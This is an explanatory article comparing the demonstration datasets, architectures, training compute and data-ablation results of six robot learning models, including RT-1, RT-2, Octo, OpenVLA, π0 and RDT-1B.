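# Data efficiency and the size of robot demonstration datasets: RT-1, RT-2, Octo, OpenVLA, π0 and RDT-1B compared

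## How does a robot learn from demonstrations, and how is the data counted?

In robot learning from demonstration, a form of imitation learning, a person carries out a task, usually by steering the robot through it, while a computer records camera images and motions. A neural network then learns to produce similar motions when it receives similar images. The trained network, called a policy, turns the robot's observations into actions. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau used this method to train a small network that steered a van along a road. For most of the time since, laboratories trained a separate policy for each robot and task, often on a few dozen or a few hundred recordings.

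Between 2022 and 2024, developers trained six models on much larger datasets: Google's RT-1 and RT-2, the openly released Octo and OpenVLA, π0 from the company Physical Intelligence, and RDT-1B, a model for two-armed robots. Each learned from at least 100,000 demonstrations that covered many tasks and, in most cases, many kinds of robot. Supporters of this approach expect larger and larger demonstration sets to make robots general, much as more text did for language models. Critics say that demonstrations are slow to collect and repetitive, and that the resulting policies still fail in situations that weren't recorded.

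### Recording one demonstration

People usually show a two-armed robot how to do a task such as folding a towel by teleoperation, which means steering the robot by remote control. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a teleoperation rig called ALOHA, which cost less than 20,000 dollars to build. The operator moves two small "leader" arms by hand, and two larger "follower" arms copy every joint angle and handle the towel. Four webcams film the scene, one from the front, one from above and one on each follower's wrist. Fifty times a second, the system stores the four images, the 14 joint readings of the followers (six joints and a gripper per arm) and the 14 positions of the leaders.

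The leader positions are the "action" that the network learns to predict. Zhao and colleagues chose them over the follower positions because the gap between the two determines how much force the follower applies. When the operator presses the crease of the towel against the table, the leader arm moves slightly below the point where the follower has to stop, and the follower's motors push harder as the gap widens. The follower positions alone would not capture this force.

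One fold might take 12 seconds, which at 50 readings a second makes 600 timesteps. Someone then attaches a short text such as "fold the towel". The instruction, the images and the actions from start to finish make up one demonstration, which many papers call an episode or a trajectory. (Some groups collect demonstrations without a robot, using a handheld gripper with a camera on it.)

Software then cuts the demonstration into training examples, one per timestep. The input is the images, joint readings and instruction at that timestep, and the correct answer is what the operator did next. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) compares this with language models, where a single passage of text yields many examples because the model can be trained to predict the next word at any point. Similarly, a demonstration of folding one towel yields about 600 examples.

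### Behaviour cloning

Training a network to predict the demonstrator's action from the robot's observations is called behaviour cloning. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, write the objective in the form that most large robot models now share:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(a_{t:t+H},\,o_t,\,\ell)\sim \mathcal{D}}\;\big[\log \pi_{\theta}(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\ell)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$ (images and joint readings), $\ell$ is the instruction, and $a_{t:t+H}$ is the sequence of $H$ actions the operator took starting at time $t$. The policy $\pi_\theta$, a network with adjustable weights $\theta$, assigns a probability to every possible sequence of $H$ actions. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the examples. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, given the observation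 and the instruction.

RT-1 predicts one action at a time and divides each dimension of the action, such as the gripper's sideways movement, into 256 bins. A network that has learned nothing gives each bin a probability of 1/256, whose natural logarithm is about −5.5. If training raises the probability of the recorded bin to one half, the logarithm rises to about −0.7. *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) minimises the negative of this logarithm, which is equivalent to maximising the logarithm itself. π0 outputs continuous motions and is trained with flow matching instead. The network learns to move random noise towards the recorded actions in ten small steps, and training penalises the squared error in the direction of movement.

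The formula doesn't measure whether the towel ends up folded, so researchers use two separate measures. Action-prediction error is the gap between predicted and recorded motion on demonstrations held back from training, and researchers can compute it without a robot. The success rate is the share of attempts in which the robot completes the task. Prediction error is a poor guide to the success rate. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), researchers at Tsinghua University and two Shanghai institutes found that prediction error often did not track real performance, so they scored more than 15,000 robot runs by hand.

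One difficulty is that errors compound. A small mistake leaves the robot in a position that no demonstration contains, so its next prediction is worse and it drifts further from the demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues report that when a robot threads a cable tie, an error of a few millimetres in the first grasp grows to more than 10 millimetres after the second.

### Action chunks

The $H$ in the formula is the length of an action chunk, a short run of future actions that the policy predicts at once. The robot carries out all or part of the chunk before the policy computes a new one. Zhao and colleagues introduced the technique to robot learning in its present form, at the same time as Diffusion Policy did. In their simulated tasks, average success rose from 1% with single actions to 44% with chunks of 100, then fell slightly with chunks of 200 and 400, when the robot moved for long stretches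 without using new images. π0 uses chunks of 50 actions, which is one second of movement at its fastest rate.

It isn't settled why chunks help so much. Zhao and colleagues argued that they give errors fewer chances to accumulate, since a policy using chunks of 100 makes only six decisions in a 600-step fold. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested this and other explanations in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* On 90 simulated tasks, they had a policy output one action at a time from an observation several steps old, and this delayed policy did as well as chunking or better. They found that people's recorded actions were easiest to predict from the image ten steps earlier, presumably because people react with a lag. In their account, chunks do reduce compounding error, but a delayed policy often reduces it enough. They attribute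 a further benefit of chunking to the policy learning many delays at once, which makes it behave like an ensemble of policies.

### Pre-training, fine-tuning and VLAs

Zhao and colleagues trained a new network for each task on 50 demonstrations, or 100 for the hardest. Large models are first pre-trained on a broad mixture of data to give them wide but rough competence. They are then fine-tuned on a smaller set of demonstrations for a particular robot or task. Company reports often call this second stage post-training.

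*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) explains that pre-training and fine-tuning need different data. Pre-training data should be varied and may be untidy, because clumsy demonstrations contain mistakes and recoveries from them. Fine-tuning data should show one fluent, consistent way of doing the task. Among the fine-tuning tasks, which included towel folding, the simplest needed about 5 hours of demonstrations and the hardest 100 hours or more. Pre-training data can also be very different from the target task. π0.5, the 2025 successor, was intended for mobile robots doing housework, but 97.6% of the examples in its first training stage came from other sources.

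A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy built on a network that learned from images and text before any robot training, usually a vision-language model that can answer questions about photographs. About 3 billion of π0's 3.3 billion weights came from such a model, PaliGemma. A network of this kind already links the word "towel" to pictures of towels before it receives any robot demonstrations, so a count of demonstrations leaves out much of a VLA's training.

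Definitions of a vision-language-action model (VLA) vary. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai and colleagues, 2025) includes any model that generates actions from visual and linguistic input and is built on at least one large vision or language model. This covers systems that only write a plan for a separate controller to execute. RT-2, OpenVLA and π0 qualify under any definition. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) treats RT-1 as a precursor but counts Octo and RDT-1B as VLAs, whereas the π0 paper states that Octo is not one.

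### Counting the data

Developers report the size of a dataset in demonstrations, timesteps, hours, tasks or environments, and there is no fixed way to convert between them. The table shows what one hour of uninterrupted recording amounts to in three hypothetical datasets.

| What the hour contains | Demonstrations | Timesteps at 3 actions a second | Timesteps at 50 actions a second |
|---|---|---|---|
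| 3-second pick-ups | 1,200 | 10,800 | 180,000 |
| 12-second towel folds | 300 | 10,800 | 180,000 |
| 10-minute laundry jobs | 6 | 10,800 | 180,000 |

The rates and durations are realistic. RT-1 sends 3 actions a second, and people need 2 to 4 seconds to carry out the instructions it learned. ALOHA records at 50 actions a second, and some of π0's laundry and table-clearing tasks last between 5 and 20 minutes. An hour of towel folding has nearly 17 times as many timesteps at the higher rate, but the number of folded towels is the same. A towel hardly moves in a fiftieth of a second, so neighbouring timesteps are almost identical. With chunks of 50 actions, two neighbouring examples share 49 of them. Fast recording helps with delicate movements, but it does not add variety to the data.

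Black and colleagues describe π0's own data both as 903 million timesteps and as about 10,000 hours, which works out to an average of 25 timesteps a second. The robots' top rate is 50, and a reader who used that rate to convert timesteps to hours would get about 5,000 hours, half the dataset's actual size. The number of demonstrations can't be worked out from either figure.

Hours of data may refer to recorded time or to the total time spent collecting it. For each task, Zhao and colleagues needed 30 to 60 minutes of work to record 10 to 20 minutes of data, because the operator had to put the objects back after each attempt and sometimes made mistakes. Counts of demonstrations may also include or exclude bad recordings. In one experiment, the Tsinghua-led team collected 3,840 demonstrations of pouring water and kept 3,765.

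"Task" is the loosest unit. In RT-1, each distinct instruction, typically a verb and an object, counts as a task, so "pick up the cup" and "pick up the plate" are two tasks, and the total exceeds 700. π0's developers report only 68 tasks, but one of these, clearing a table, involves many sorts of dishes, cutlery and rubbish. Those 68 tasks may well cover a wider range of behaviour than RT-1's larger set.

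Environments are the places where people record demonstrations, such as different kitchens. The total number of demonstrations doesn't show how many environments they cover. For example, 1,600 demonstrations of towel folding could come from 32 homes, with 50 demonstrations and a different towel in each, or from a single laboratory table with a single towel. The Tsinghua-led team therefore counts environments, objects and demonstrations separately.

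The mix of data a network trains on usually differs from the mix its developers have, because they seldom sample their sources in proportion to size. For π0, Black and colleagues weighted each combination of task and robot by $n^{0.43}$, where $n$ is its number of samples, so a combination with 100 times as many samples as another received only about 7 times the weight.

Kadam and Parsa ran into these problems in their survey, where only 16 of the 43 robot-arm works give a single count of demonstrations. Several give only hours, or phrases such as "thousands of hours". Kadam and Parsa conclude that like-for-like comparison of data efficiency is impossible. The leading developers have since moved towards reporting hours, and 10,000 to 20,000 hours of robot data is now a common figure. Some add thousands of hours of video of people at work, which contains no robot motor commands.

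### Four kinds of generalisation

A policy generalises if it works in situations that its demonstrations did not contain. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, found that each research group tests this in its own way. They sorted the possible changes in situation into 22 types, based on whether a change alters the camera image, the instruction, the motion the robot must make, or some mix of these. Four broader kinds are enough for judging the value of more data.

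With **new positions**, the same towel lies on the same table, but further to the left or at an angle, so both the image and the correct motion change. Many impressive success rates cover only this kind of change. For example, Zhao and colleagues' policy put a battery into a remote control in 96% of 25 attempts, with the remote control starting at varying points along a 15-centimetre line.

**New objects of a known kind.** The robot gets a towel that nobody used in the demonstrations. If only the colour differs, the old motion still works and the policy only has to ignore the change. A larger or thicker towel requires a different motion.

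**New environments.** The robot moves to another kitchen, where the light, background and clutter are different. Some of these differences affect only the image, but a higher worktop also changes the motion the robot has to make.

In a **new task**, the instruction asks for something that no demonstration showed, such as hanging the towel on a rail. The Tsinghua-led team left new tasks out of its study because it thought they would probably take vast amounts of data from thousands of tasks.

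The meaning of "new task" depends on how a team counts tasks and on what help the policy receives. Under RT-1's definition, combining a familiar verb with a familiar object for the first time makes a new task. Black and colleagues presented towel folding as a new task for π0, and they rated it easy because the pre-training data included shirt folding. They also gave the model towel demonstrations before they tested it. Learning a task from a little extra data is a different ability from carrying out an instruction that no demonstration covered.

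## How much data did the six models train on?

The training sets grew nearly eightfold in under two years, counted in demonstrations. RT-1 trained on about 130,000 demonstrations in December 2022, Octo on about 800,000 in May 2024, OpenVLA on 970,000 a month later, and RDT-1B on more than a million that October. These totals overlap because the teams reused one another's recordings. RT-2's robot data came from RT-1, and the same recordings made up a good part of the training data for Octo, OpenVLA and RDT-1B. Much of this sharing went through Open X-Embodiment, a public pool of datasets from 22 kinds of robot. Physical Intelligence, by contrast, recorded most of π0's data itself and counts it in timesteps and hours.

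The last column of the table gives estimates of the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train each model except RT-1. The estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and do not all cover the same stages of training.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Robot data | Tasks | Robots | Public share of robot data | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
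| RT-1 | Dec 2022 | 35 million | about 130,000 demonstrations | 744 | 13 of one kind | none | – |
| RT-2 | July 2023 | 5 to 55 billion | RT-1's demonstrations | as RT-1 | as RT-1 | none | 5.7 × 10²³ |
| Octo | May 2024 | 93 million | about 800,000 demonstrations | many | many kinds, in 25 datasets | all | 5.8 × 10²⁰ |
| OpenVLA | June 2024 | 7 billion | about 970,000 demonstrations | many | many kinds, all controlled as single arms | all | 1.1 × 10²³ |
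| π0 | Oct 2024 | 3.3 billion | about 10,000 hours (903 million timesteps), plus public data | 68 in its own data | 7 configurations in its own data | 9.1% of the training mixture | 6.1 × 10²² |
| RDT-1B | Oct 2024 | 1.2 billion | over 1 million demonstrations, then over 6,000 for fine-tuning | over 300 in fine-tuning | many kinds in 46 datasets, then one two-armed robot | all of pre-training, little of fine-tuning | 4.1 × 10²² |

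### Google's kitchen recordings

Brohan and colleagues collected RT-1's training data over 17 months with 13 robots made by Everyday Robots. Each robot has wheels and one seven-jointed arm with a two-fingered gripper. People demonstrated the tasks in purpose-built "robot classrooms", stretches of kitchen counter modelled on two real office kitchens. The team trained only on successful demonstrations, each labelled with its instruction. Each robot averaged roughly 590 demonstrations a month, or fewer than 30 per working day.

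RT-1's 130,000 demonstrations cover 744 tasks, or about 175 per task on average. Many of these tasks are similar, since every distinct instruction counts as one, so the data mostly consists of a few skills practised on many objects. Of the 744 instructions, 337 are for moving one object near another, 162 for taking an object out of a container and putting it on the counter, 130 for picking something up, and 84 for putting something into a container. Those four skills make up 96% of the list. Another six instructions are for opening and closing drawers, and a last group of nine includes opening a jar of pistachios and pulling a napkin from a dispenser.

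If RT-1's 130,000 demonstrations averaged 15 seconds each, which is a guess, they would total about 540 hours, roughly a twentieth of what Physical Intelligence recorded for π0. People do the same tasks in 2 to 4 seconds, but steering a robot through them takes longer.

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) added no new robot data. It combined the RT-1 demonstrations with the web data behind two existing vision-language models, which included captioned pictures, questions and answers about images, and documents that mix pictures with text. The team trained on both kinds of data at once and raised the sampling weight of the robot data to balance the two. Web-trained models learn from billions of images and words, and the team thought robot data was unlikely to reach that scale in the near future. They intended the RT-1 demonstrations to teach the model how to move, and the web data to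 teach it what things are and what words mean. They acknowledged that RT-2 could apply its skills in new ways but that its physical skills stayed within the range of the robot data.

### The shared pool

*Transfer Learning in Robotics* (2023) described Open X-Embodiment as 60 datasets from 22 kinds of robot arm. The collection kept growing. *Octo* (Ghosh, Walke and colleagues, 2024) put it at about 1.5 million demonstrations, and *OpenVLA* (Kim, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) at more than 70 datasets and 2 million demonstrations. Both teams selected their pre-training data from this pool and collected none of their own.

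Ghosh and colleagues kept 25 datasets. They dropped those without camera images, those whose actions were not small displacements of the gripper, and those that were very repetitive, low in resolution or devoted to niche tasks. They then doubled the weight of the more varied datasets and reduced the weight of a few with many near-identical recordings. Even so, three sources supplied 51% of the training examples, at 17% each: the RT-1 kitchen data, the Bridge dataset, and recordings from Kuka industrial arms. Several of the other 22 datasets contributed less than half a percent each. Only 27% of the data had images from a camera on the robot's wrist, and only 56% had a text instruction. Where the text was missing, the team gave the model an image from later in the same recording and trained it to reach that state.

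The Kuka recordings come from QT-Opt, a 2018 project in which robots learned by trial and error to grasp objects from a bin, so they are not demonstrations in the usual sense. Brohan and colleagues used the same data in one RT-1 experiment and counted 209,000 successful grasps, none of them demonstrated by a person. If Octo's 800,000 episodes include all of these, robots working alone produced about a quarter of the total.

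Kim and colleagues restricted OpenVLA's data to recordings of single arms with at least one camera viewing the scene from outside, and they used Octo's mixture weights for the remaining datasets. They also tried adding the newer DROID dataset, which has 76,000 recordings from 564 scenes, at a weight of 10%. The model's accuracy in predicting DROID's actions stayed low, so they removed the dataset for the final third of training. They suspected that fitting such varied data would take a larger model or a higher weight. The model therefore did not learn equally well from all 970,000 recordings the team assembled. Training went through the data 27 times, whereas language models typically go through theirs once or twice.

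Researchers still use the pool. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) presents a model that has Open X-Embodiment as its only source of pre-training data.

### Data for two-armed robots

The public data mostly shows single arms moving objects around, which is of limited help to a robot that has to fold a shirt. Physical Intelligence therefore recorded its own data on seven robot configurations: two single arms, three fixed pairs of arms and two wheeled robots with a pair of arms each. Of the 903 million timesteps, 797 million (88%) come from two-armed robots. Black and colleagues do not say over what period they collected the data. If the 10,000 hours were spread evenly over the 68 tasks, each task would have about 147 hours. RT-1's 175 demonstrations per task would come to about 45 minutes at 15 seconds each. Much of that gap exists because Black and colleagues define a task broadly. The hours were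 also not spread evenly, and laundry folding has more than its share.

Public data, including Open X-Embodiment, Bridge and DROID, makes up 9.1% of π0's training mixture. Black and colleagues valued it for its range of objects and places. They say in one passage that they used all of Open X-Embodiment, but in another that they used a subset chosen by OpenVLA's developers. If they used the subset, RT-1's kitchen recordings probably went into all six models.

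At the robots' top rate of 50 timesteps a second, π0's 903 million timesteps would last only about 5,000 of the reported 10,000 hours. Part of the explanation is that some of the robots run more slowly. According to the paper's appendix, the single arms (a UR5e and a Franka) and the pair of UR5e arms run at 20 actions a second. If the team recorded at the same rates, the 106 million single-arm timesteps last about 1,470 hours instead of 590, and the total rises to about 5,900. To reach 10,000 hours, the UR5e pair would have to account for about 490 million of the 797 million two-armed timesteps, or a little over 60%. This is possible, but it would be a surprisingly large share for one of several two-armed platforms. Alternatively, the hours may include time that the timesteps leave out, such as pauses removed before training.

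RDT-1B's developers at Tsinghua University had far less data of their own and relied on pre-training to make up for it. In *RDT-1B*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) pooled 46 public datasets with more than a million demonstrations, most of them from single arms. Like Physical Intelligence, they kept the largest datasets from dominating. They first weighted each dataset by the square root of its size, so that one with 100 times as many recordings as another received 10 times the weight, and then adjusted the weights by hand for variety and quality. The RT-1 data received 9% of the weight. A dataset from Mobile ALOHA, the two-armed robot they were targeting, received 5% despite having only about a thousand recordings, roughly 0.1% of the total. Two simulators, ManiSkill and CALVIN, supplied about 9% of the samples.

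The fine-tuning set has more than 6,000 demonstrations on a Mobile ALOHA robot, covering over 15 rooms and more than 100 objects. The team and some volunteers recorded all but 140 of them, which came from another open dataset. The demonstrations cover over 300 tasks, from plugging in cables to writing out equations on a whiteboard. That averages about 20 per task, but pouring water has 350, pushing the joystick that steers a robot dog has 68, and folding a pair of shorts has one. Liu and colleagues write that pooling expanded their data by three orders of magnitude, but going from 6,000 demonstrations to a million is about a 170-fold increase, closer to two orders of magnitude. They also describe the RT-1 recordings as coming from 13 embodiments, whereas Brohan and colleagues describe 13 robots of a single design.

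Liu and colleagues called RDT-1B's pre-training collection the largest of its kind, and in the same month Black and colleagues said the same of π0's. Both could be right, because Liu's team counted demonstrations and Black's team counted hours. For example, a million demonstrations of 15 seconds each would last about 4,200 hours.

### From images to actions

RT-1, RT-2 and OpenVLA treat movement as a kind of text. RT-1 passes each of the last six camera images through an image network that Google had trained to classify photographs. The instruction, converted into a list of numbers, adjusts that network's layers so that it picks out what matters for the task. Another step compresses each image from 81 tokens (small units of information) to 8. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, reads the resulting 48 tokens and chooses one of 256 bins for each of 11 quantities.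 Seven control the arm and gripper, three move the wheeled base, and one switches between moving the arm, moving the base and stopping. The compression was needed because the robot needs three decisions a second and the network had less than a tenth of a second for each.

RT-2 starts from a model that already answers questions about images. Brohan and colleagues rewrote each robot action as a string of eight whole numbers: a stop signal, three changes in position, three in rotation, and how far to open the gripper. One of their two base models, PaLI-X, already had a token for each number. For the other, PaLM-E, they reassigned the 256 tokens it used least. The model then learned to answer an instruction with the right numbers. The 55-billion-parameter version was too big to run on the robot, so it ran on a cluster of Google's chips and sent one to three actions a second over the network.

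OpenVLA uses the same recipe with openly available parts. Its base, Prismatic-7B, joins two image networks to Meta's language model Llama 2. It takes a single image and outputs seven action tokens about six times a second on one consumer graphics card. Kim and colleagues set the bins to cover the 1st to 99th percentile of recorded movements, because a few extreme movements would otherwise have made the bins coarse. Zhong and colleagues note that many later models have used OpenVLA as their starting point. Some of its design has dated, and *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a revision that replaced the action tokens with a small network that outputs continuous values.

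Tokens are awkward for fast, two-armed work because a model like OpenVLA would have to generate each number in turn, and a chunk of 50 actions for a robot with 14 controls holds 700 numbers. Octo, RDT-1B and π0 start from random numbers and refine the whole chunk together.

This also helps when there is more than one correct movement. Liu and colleagues give the example of a two-armed robot reaching for a cube, which it could take with either hand. A network trained to output a single best guess tends to average the two options and may move both hands halfway. A diffusion model learns the spread of possible actions and can commit to one. During training, Liu and colleagues add random noise to the recorded actions $a$ and ask the network $f_\theta$ to recover them, minimising the squared error

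$$\Big\| a - f_\theta\big(\ell,\, o,\, \sqrt{\bar\alpha^k}\,a + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha^k}\,\epsilon,\, k\big) \Big\|^2 ,$$

where $\ell$ is the instruction, $o$ the observation, $\epsilon$ the noise and $k$ the noise level. The factor $\bar\alpha^k$ shrinks as $k$ rises, so at high levels the network sees almost nothing but noise. To act, the robot begins with pure noise and cleans it up step by step. This would normally take 100 steps, but a faster sampling method needs only five, so RDT-1B produces six chunks of 64 actions a second.

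RDT-1B's other main technique is a shared action format that lets it learn from very different robots. Every action becomes a list of 128 slots, each with a fixed physical meaning, such as the position of a right-arm joint or the speed of the left gripper. A single-armed robot fills only the right-arm slots, and a marker shows which slots are empty so that the network does not treat them as commands to stand still. Liu and colleagues kept the values in physical units so that a metre means the same thing on every robot.

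Octo's transformer processes the instruction and the two most recent images once, and a very small network then uses the result in 20 noise-removal steps. Ghosh and colleagues designed Octo so that other laboratories could add new cameras or a different arm without retraining the whole model.

π0 uses flow matching, a close relative of diffusion with a simpler path from noise to action. Black and colleagues mix the recorded chunk $A$ with noise in proportion to a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1,

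$$A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon ,$$

and train the network to predict the direction from the noise to the recorded actions, $A - \epsilon$. (Their paper prints this with the opposite sign, which would lead away from the recorded actions.) To act, the robot starts at $\tau = 0$ with pure noise and moves a tenth of the way along the predicted direction ten times. PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside π0, reads the images and the instruction once, and a smaller network of 300 million parameters does the ten steps. On a consumer graphics card the whole computation takes 73 milliseconds, and the faster robots carry out half a second of movement before the next one.

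RT-1, Octo and RDT-1B do not start from a vision-language model, but parts of them were trained on data other than robot data. RT-1 uses pretrained image and sentence encoders. Octo uses a pretrained language encoder with 111 million parameters, more than the 93 million in Octo itself. RDT-1B uses a pretrained image encoder and a very large pretrained language encoder, and Liu and colleagues left both unchanged during training. The parameter counts for Octo and RDT-1B exclude these encoders.

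### Training computation

Epoch AI estimates that RT-2 took about a thousand times as much computation to train as Octo, even though Octo trained on six times as many robot recordings. Much of RT-2's extra computation went into training on data other than robot recordings.

The Octo and RDT-1B papers give enough detail to check Epoch AI's compute estimates for those models. Octo's main training run took 14 hours on 64 Google TPU v4 chips, and RDT-1B's pre-training took a month on 48 Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI's estimate is about two thirds of what the chips could do at full speed in that time for Octo, and about a third for RDT-1B. Both fractions are plausible for real training runs, so the estimates appear to cover robot training only.

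Epoch AI's figure for OpenVLA, 1.1 × 10²³ operations, must cover more than robot training. Kim and colleagues trained the model on 64 Nvidia A100 chips for 14 days, a total of 21,500 chip-hours. Even at full speed, those chips could have performed only about 2.4 × 10²² operations, less than a quarter of Epoch AI's figure. The estimate probably includes the original training of Llama 2, OpenVLA's base language model. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter version on 2 trillion tokens, which comes to 8.4 × 10²² operations by the standard approximation of six operations per parameter per token. Adding the robot training gives almost exactly Epoch AI's figure. If so, robot data accounts for about a fifth of OpenVLA's computation, and its robot training took less computation than RDT-1B's. π0's figure probably includes its base model too, since Epoch AI gives the same 6.1 × 10²² for π0.5, which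 learned from a different mix of data.

Even with the base models included, the totals are small compared with those in the wider field of AI. In Epoch AI's data, which runs to mid-2025, the largest robot manipulation models typically used about 1% of the computation of leading AI models in other areas. Epoch AI concluded that computation was not what limited these robots.

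## What did the extra data buy in the six papers' own experiments?

Adding robot data usually raised success rates, especially when the new data contained something different, such as other objects, tasks or robots. Only one experiment, in the RT-1 paper, changed the number of demonstrations while keeping the same tasks. In the other experiments, the number and variety of demonstrations grew together, or the robot data stayed fixed while the developers changed the web data or the size of the network.

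The table lists the experiments that come closest to isolating one cause. They all date from 2022 to 2024, and newer models have replaced the ones tested, but the results are still useful as measurements of the effect of data.

| Model | What the team changed | Success rate | What the gain reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | half of the demonstrations → all, same tasks | 50% → 73% in new situations | more demonstrations |
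| RT-1 | three quarters of the tasks → all | 54% → 73% in new situations | more varied demonstrations |
| RT-1 | added 518,000 simulated pick-ups | 23% → 87% on objects known only from simulation | more varied data |
| RT-1 | added 209,000 grasps by another robot | 22% → 39% at picking from a bin | more varied data |
| RT-2, 5 billion parameters | random starting weights → web pre-training | 9% → 42% in new situations | web pre-training |
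| RT-2 | 5 billion → 55 billion parameters | 44% → 63% in new situations | a bigger model |
| Octo | 1 dataset → 11 → 25 | 43% → 60% → 83% | number and variety together |
| OpenVLA | no robot pre-training → 970,000 demonstrations | 43% → 67% after fine-tuning | number and variety together |

### Fewer demonstrations or fewer tasks

Brohan and colleagues trained the same RT-1 network on their full kitchen dataset and on four reduced versions of it. Three versions kept every task but capped the number of demonstrations per task at 200, 100 or 50, which left 51%, 37% and 22% of the data. The fourth dropped the quarter of the tasks with the fewest demonstrations, which removed only 3% of the data.

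They then ran each policy on real robots. One test used instructions from the training data. Three others measured generalisation to new combinations of familiar verbs and objects, to counters cluttered with extra objects, and to unfamiliar kitchens or tablecloths. The "average" column is the mean of those three.

| Training data | Known tasks | New instructions | Clutter | New backgrounds | Average of the last three |
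|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 97% | 76% | 83% | 59% | 73% |
| 51%, all tasks | 71% | 52% | 39% | 59% | 50% |
| 37%, all tasks | 55% | 57% | 35% | 47% | 46% |
| 22%, all tasks | 59% | 14% | 31% | 41% | 29% |
| 97%, three quarters of the tasks | 86% | 67% | 42% | 53% | 54% |

The RT-1 paper concludes that variety matters more than quantity. Removing 186 of the 744 tasks took out only 3% of the 130,000 demonstrations, about 3,900 or roughly 21 per task, yet lowered generalisation by 19 points. Removing about 64,000 demonstrations of the more common tasks lowered it by 23 points.

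The result is weaker than it looks because the tests were small. The percentages for new instructions are consistent with 21 attempts, so the drop from 76% to 67% would be a drop from 16 successes to 14. Most of the loss from narrowing the dataset came from the clutter test. More data also didn't always help, since the policy trained on 22% of the data did slightly better on known tasks than the one trained on 37%. The team made only one narrow dataset, so the experiment doesn't show whether leaving out a different quarter of the tasks would have hurt as much.

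The pattern reverses on known tasks, where halving the data lowered success by 26 points and reducing its variety lowered it by 11. In this experiment, more repetition mostly improved reliability on familiar tasks, while variety was the more efficient way to improve generalisation.

### Data from a simulator and from another robot

Brohan and colleagues also tested whether RT-1 could use data that its own robots had not produced. They trained a policy by trial and error in a simulator to pick up objects that the real robots had never handled, and collected 518,000 successful pick-ups, four times the number of real demonstrations. They then retrained RT-1 on both sets and tested it only on real robots.

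With half a million extra recordings, success at picking up real versions of the simulated objects rose from 23% to 87%. Success at moving one of these objects next to another, which the robot had practised only with other objects, rose from 7% to 33%. On tasks and objects already in the real data, success was almost unchanged, going from 92% to 90%.

The other test used the 209,000 Kuka grasps from QT-Opt. The Kuka arms move differently from Google's robots, so the team converted the recordings to RT-1's action format. They also labelled each recording "pick anything". They then tested Google's robot on picking objects out of a similar bin. They added wires to the robot and coloured its gripper grey to make the scene look more like the Kuka recordings.

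RT-1 succeeded in 22% of 72 attempts when trained only on its own data, and in 39% when the Kuka data was added. Trained on the Kuka data alone, it failed every time, so the other robot's data helped only when combined with RT-1's own. The gain was modest, at about 12 extra successes, and the adjustments to the robot's appearance probably contributed to it.

### Web pre-training and model size

In RT-2, Brohan and colleagues kept the robot data fixed and varied other parts of the setup. They averaged results over six tests, which covered unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, each in an easy and a hard version. A 5-billion-parameter network that started from random weights and learned only from robot data scored 9%. Nearly all of its successes came from the easy background test, which mostly used familiar objects. The same network scored 42% when it started from the weights of a vision-language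 model trained on web data.

Continuing to train on web data alongside the robot data (co-fine-tuning) made little difference at that size (44%), but at 55 billion parameters it raised the score from 52% to 63%. Brohan and colleagues think the mixture keeps the model from forgetting what it learned from the web.

RT-1, with 35 million parameters and the same robot data, averaged 32% on these tests, far better than a network more than a hundred times larger that had no pre-training. RT-1 also had some help from other data, since its image network had first learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Removing that step cut RT-1's success on new instructions from 76% to 43%, while halving the robot data cut it to 52%.

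Model size alone doesn't explain RT-2's lead, since a 12-billion-parameter version built on PaLM-E matched the 55-billion-parameter version at 62% on the same tests. The smaller version may have benefited from PaLM-E's earlier training on robot images for planning tasks, though that training included no low-level actions.

RT-2 did about as well as RT-1 on familiar tasks, with 91% and 93% for its two main versions against 92% for RT-1. It was better at recognising things. When an instruction required the robot to understand a symbol, do simple arithmetic or pick out a celebrity's photograph, RT-1 succeeded in 17% of attempts and the 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2 in 60%. RT-2 still had only the movements in the robot data, so it did badly at wiping with a towel, folding one, or grasping an object by its handle. Fixing these failures would have required different robot data. The team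 did not test how much more would be needed, or how little would have been enough for the skills RT-2 did have.

### Octo's three mixtures

Ghosh and colleagues trained the 27-million-parameter version of Octo on three sets of data and tested each policy in 40 attempts on a WidowX, a small, inexpensive arm. The narrowest set was Bridge, recorded on the same kind of arm. The next was the mixture of 11 datasets that Google had used for RT-1-X and RT-2-X, versions of RT-1 and RT-2 retrained on about 350,000 demonstrations from the shared pool. The widest was Octo's own mixture of 25 datasets and 800,000 episodes. The success rate rose from 43% with Bridge to 60% with the 11 datasets and 83% with Octo's mixture.

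The results by task show where each step helped. In two tasks the robot followed a written instruction, and in the other two it had to match a photograph of the finished state, using objects that don't appear in Bridge.

| Training data | Written instruction (20 attempts) | Photograph of the goal, new objects (20 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge only | 45% | 40% |
| 11 datasets | 80% | 40% |
| 25 datasets | 85% | 80% |

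Going from one dataset to 11 improved performance only on tasks given as written instructions, and going from 11 to 25 helped almost only on tasks with new objects. Each cell covers just 20 attempts, so the exact numbers are rough. The experiment also can't separate the effect of more data from that of more varied data, because each step added both. Ghosh and colleagues took the trend as a sign that adding even more datasets might help.

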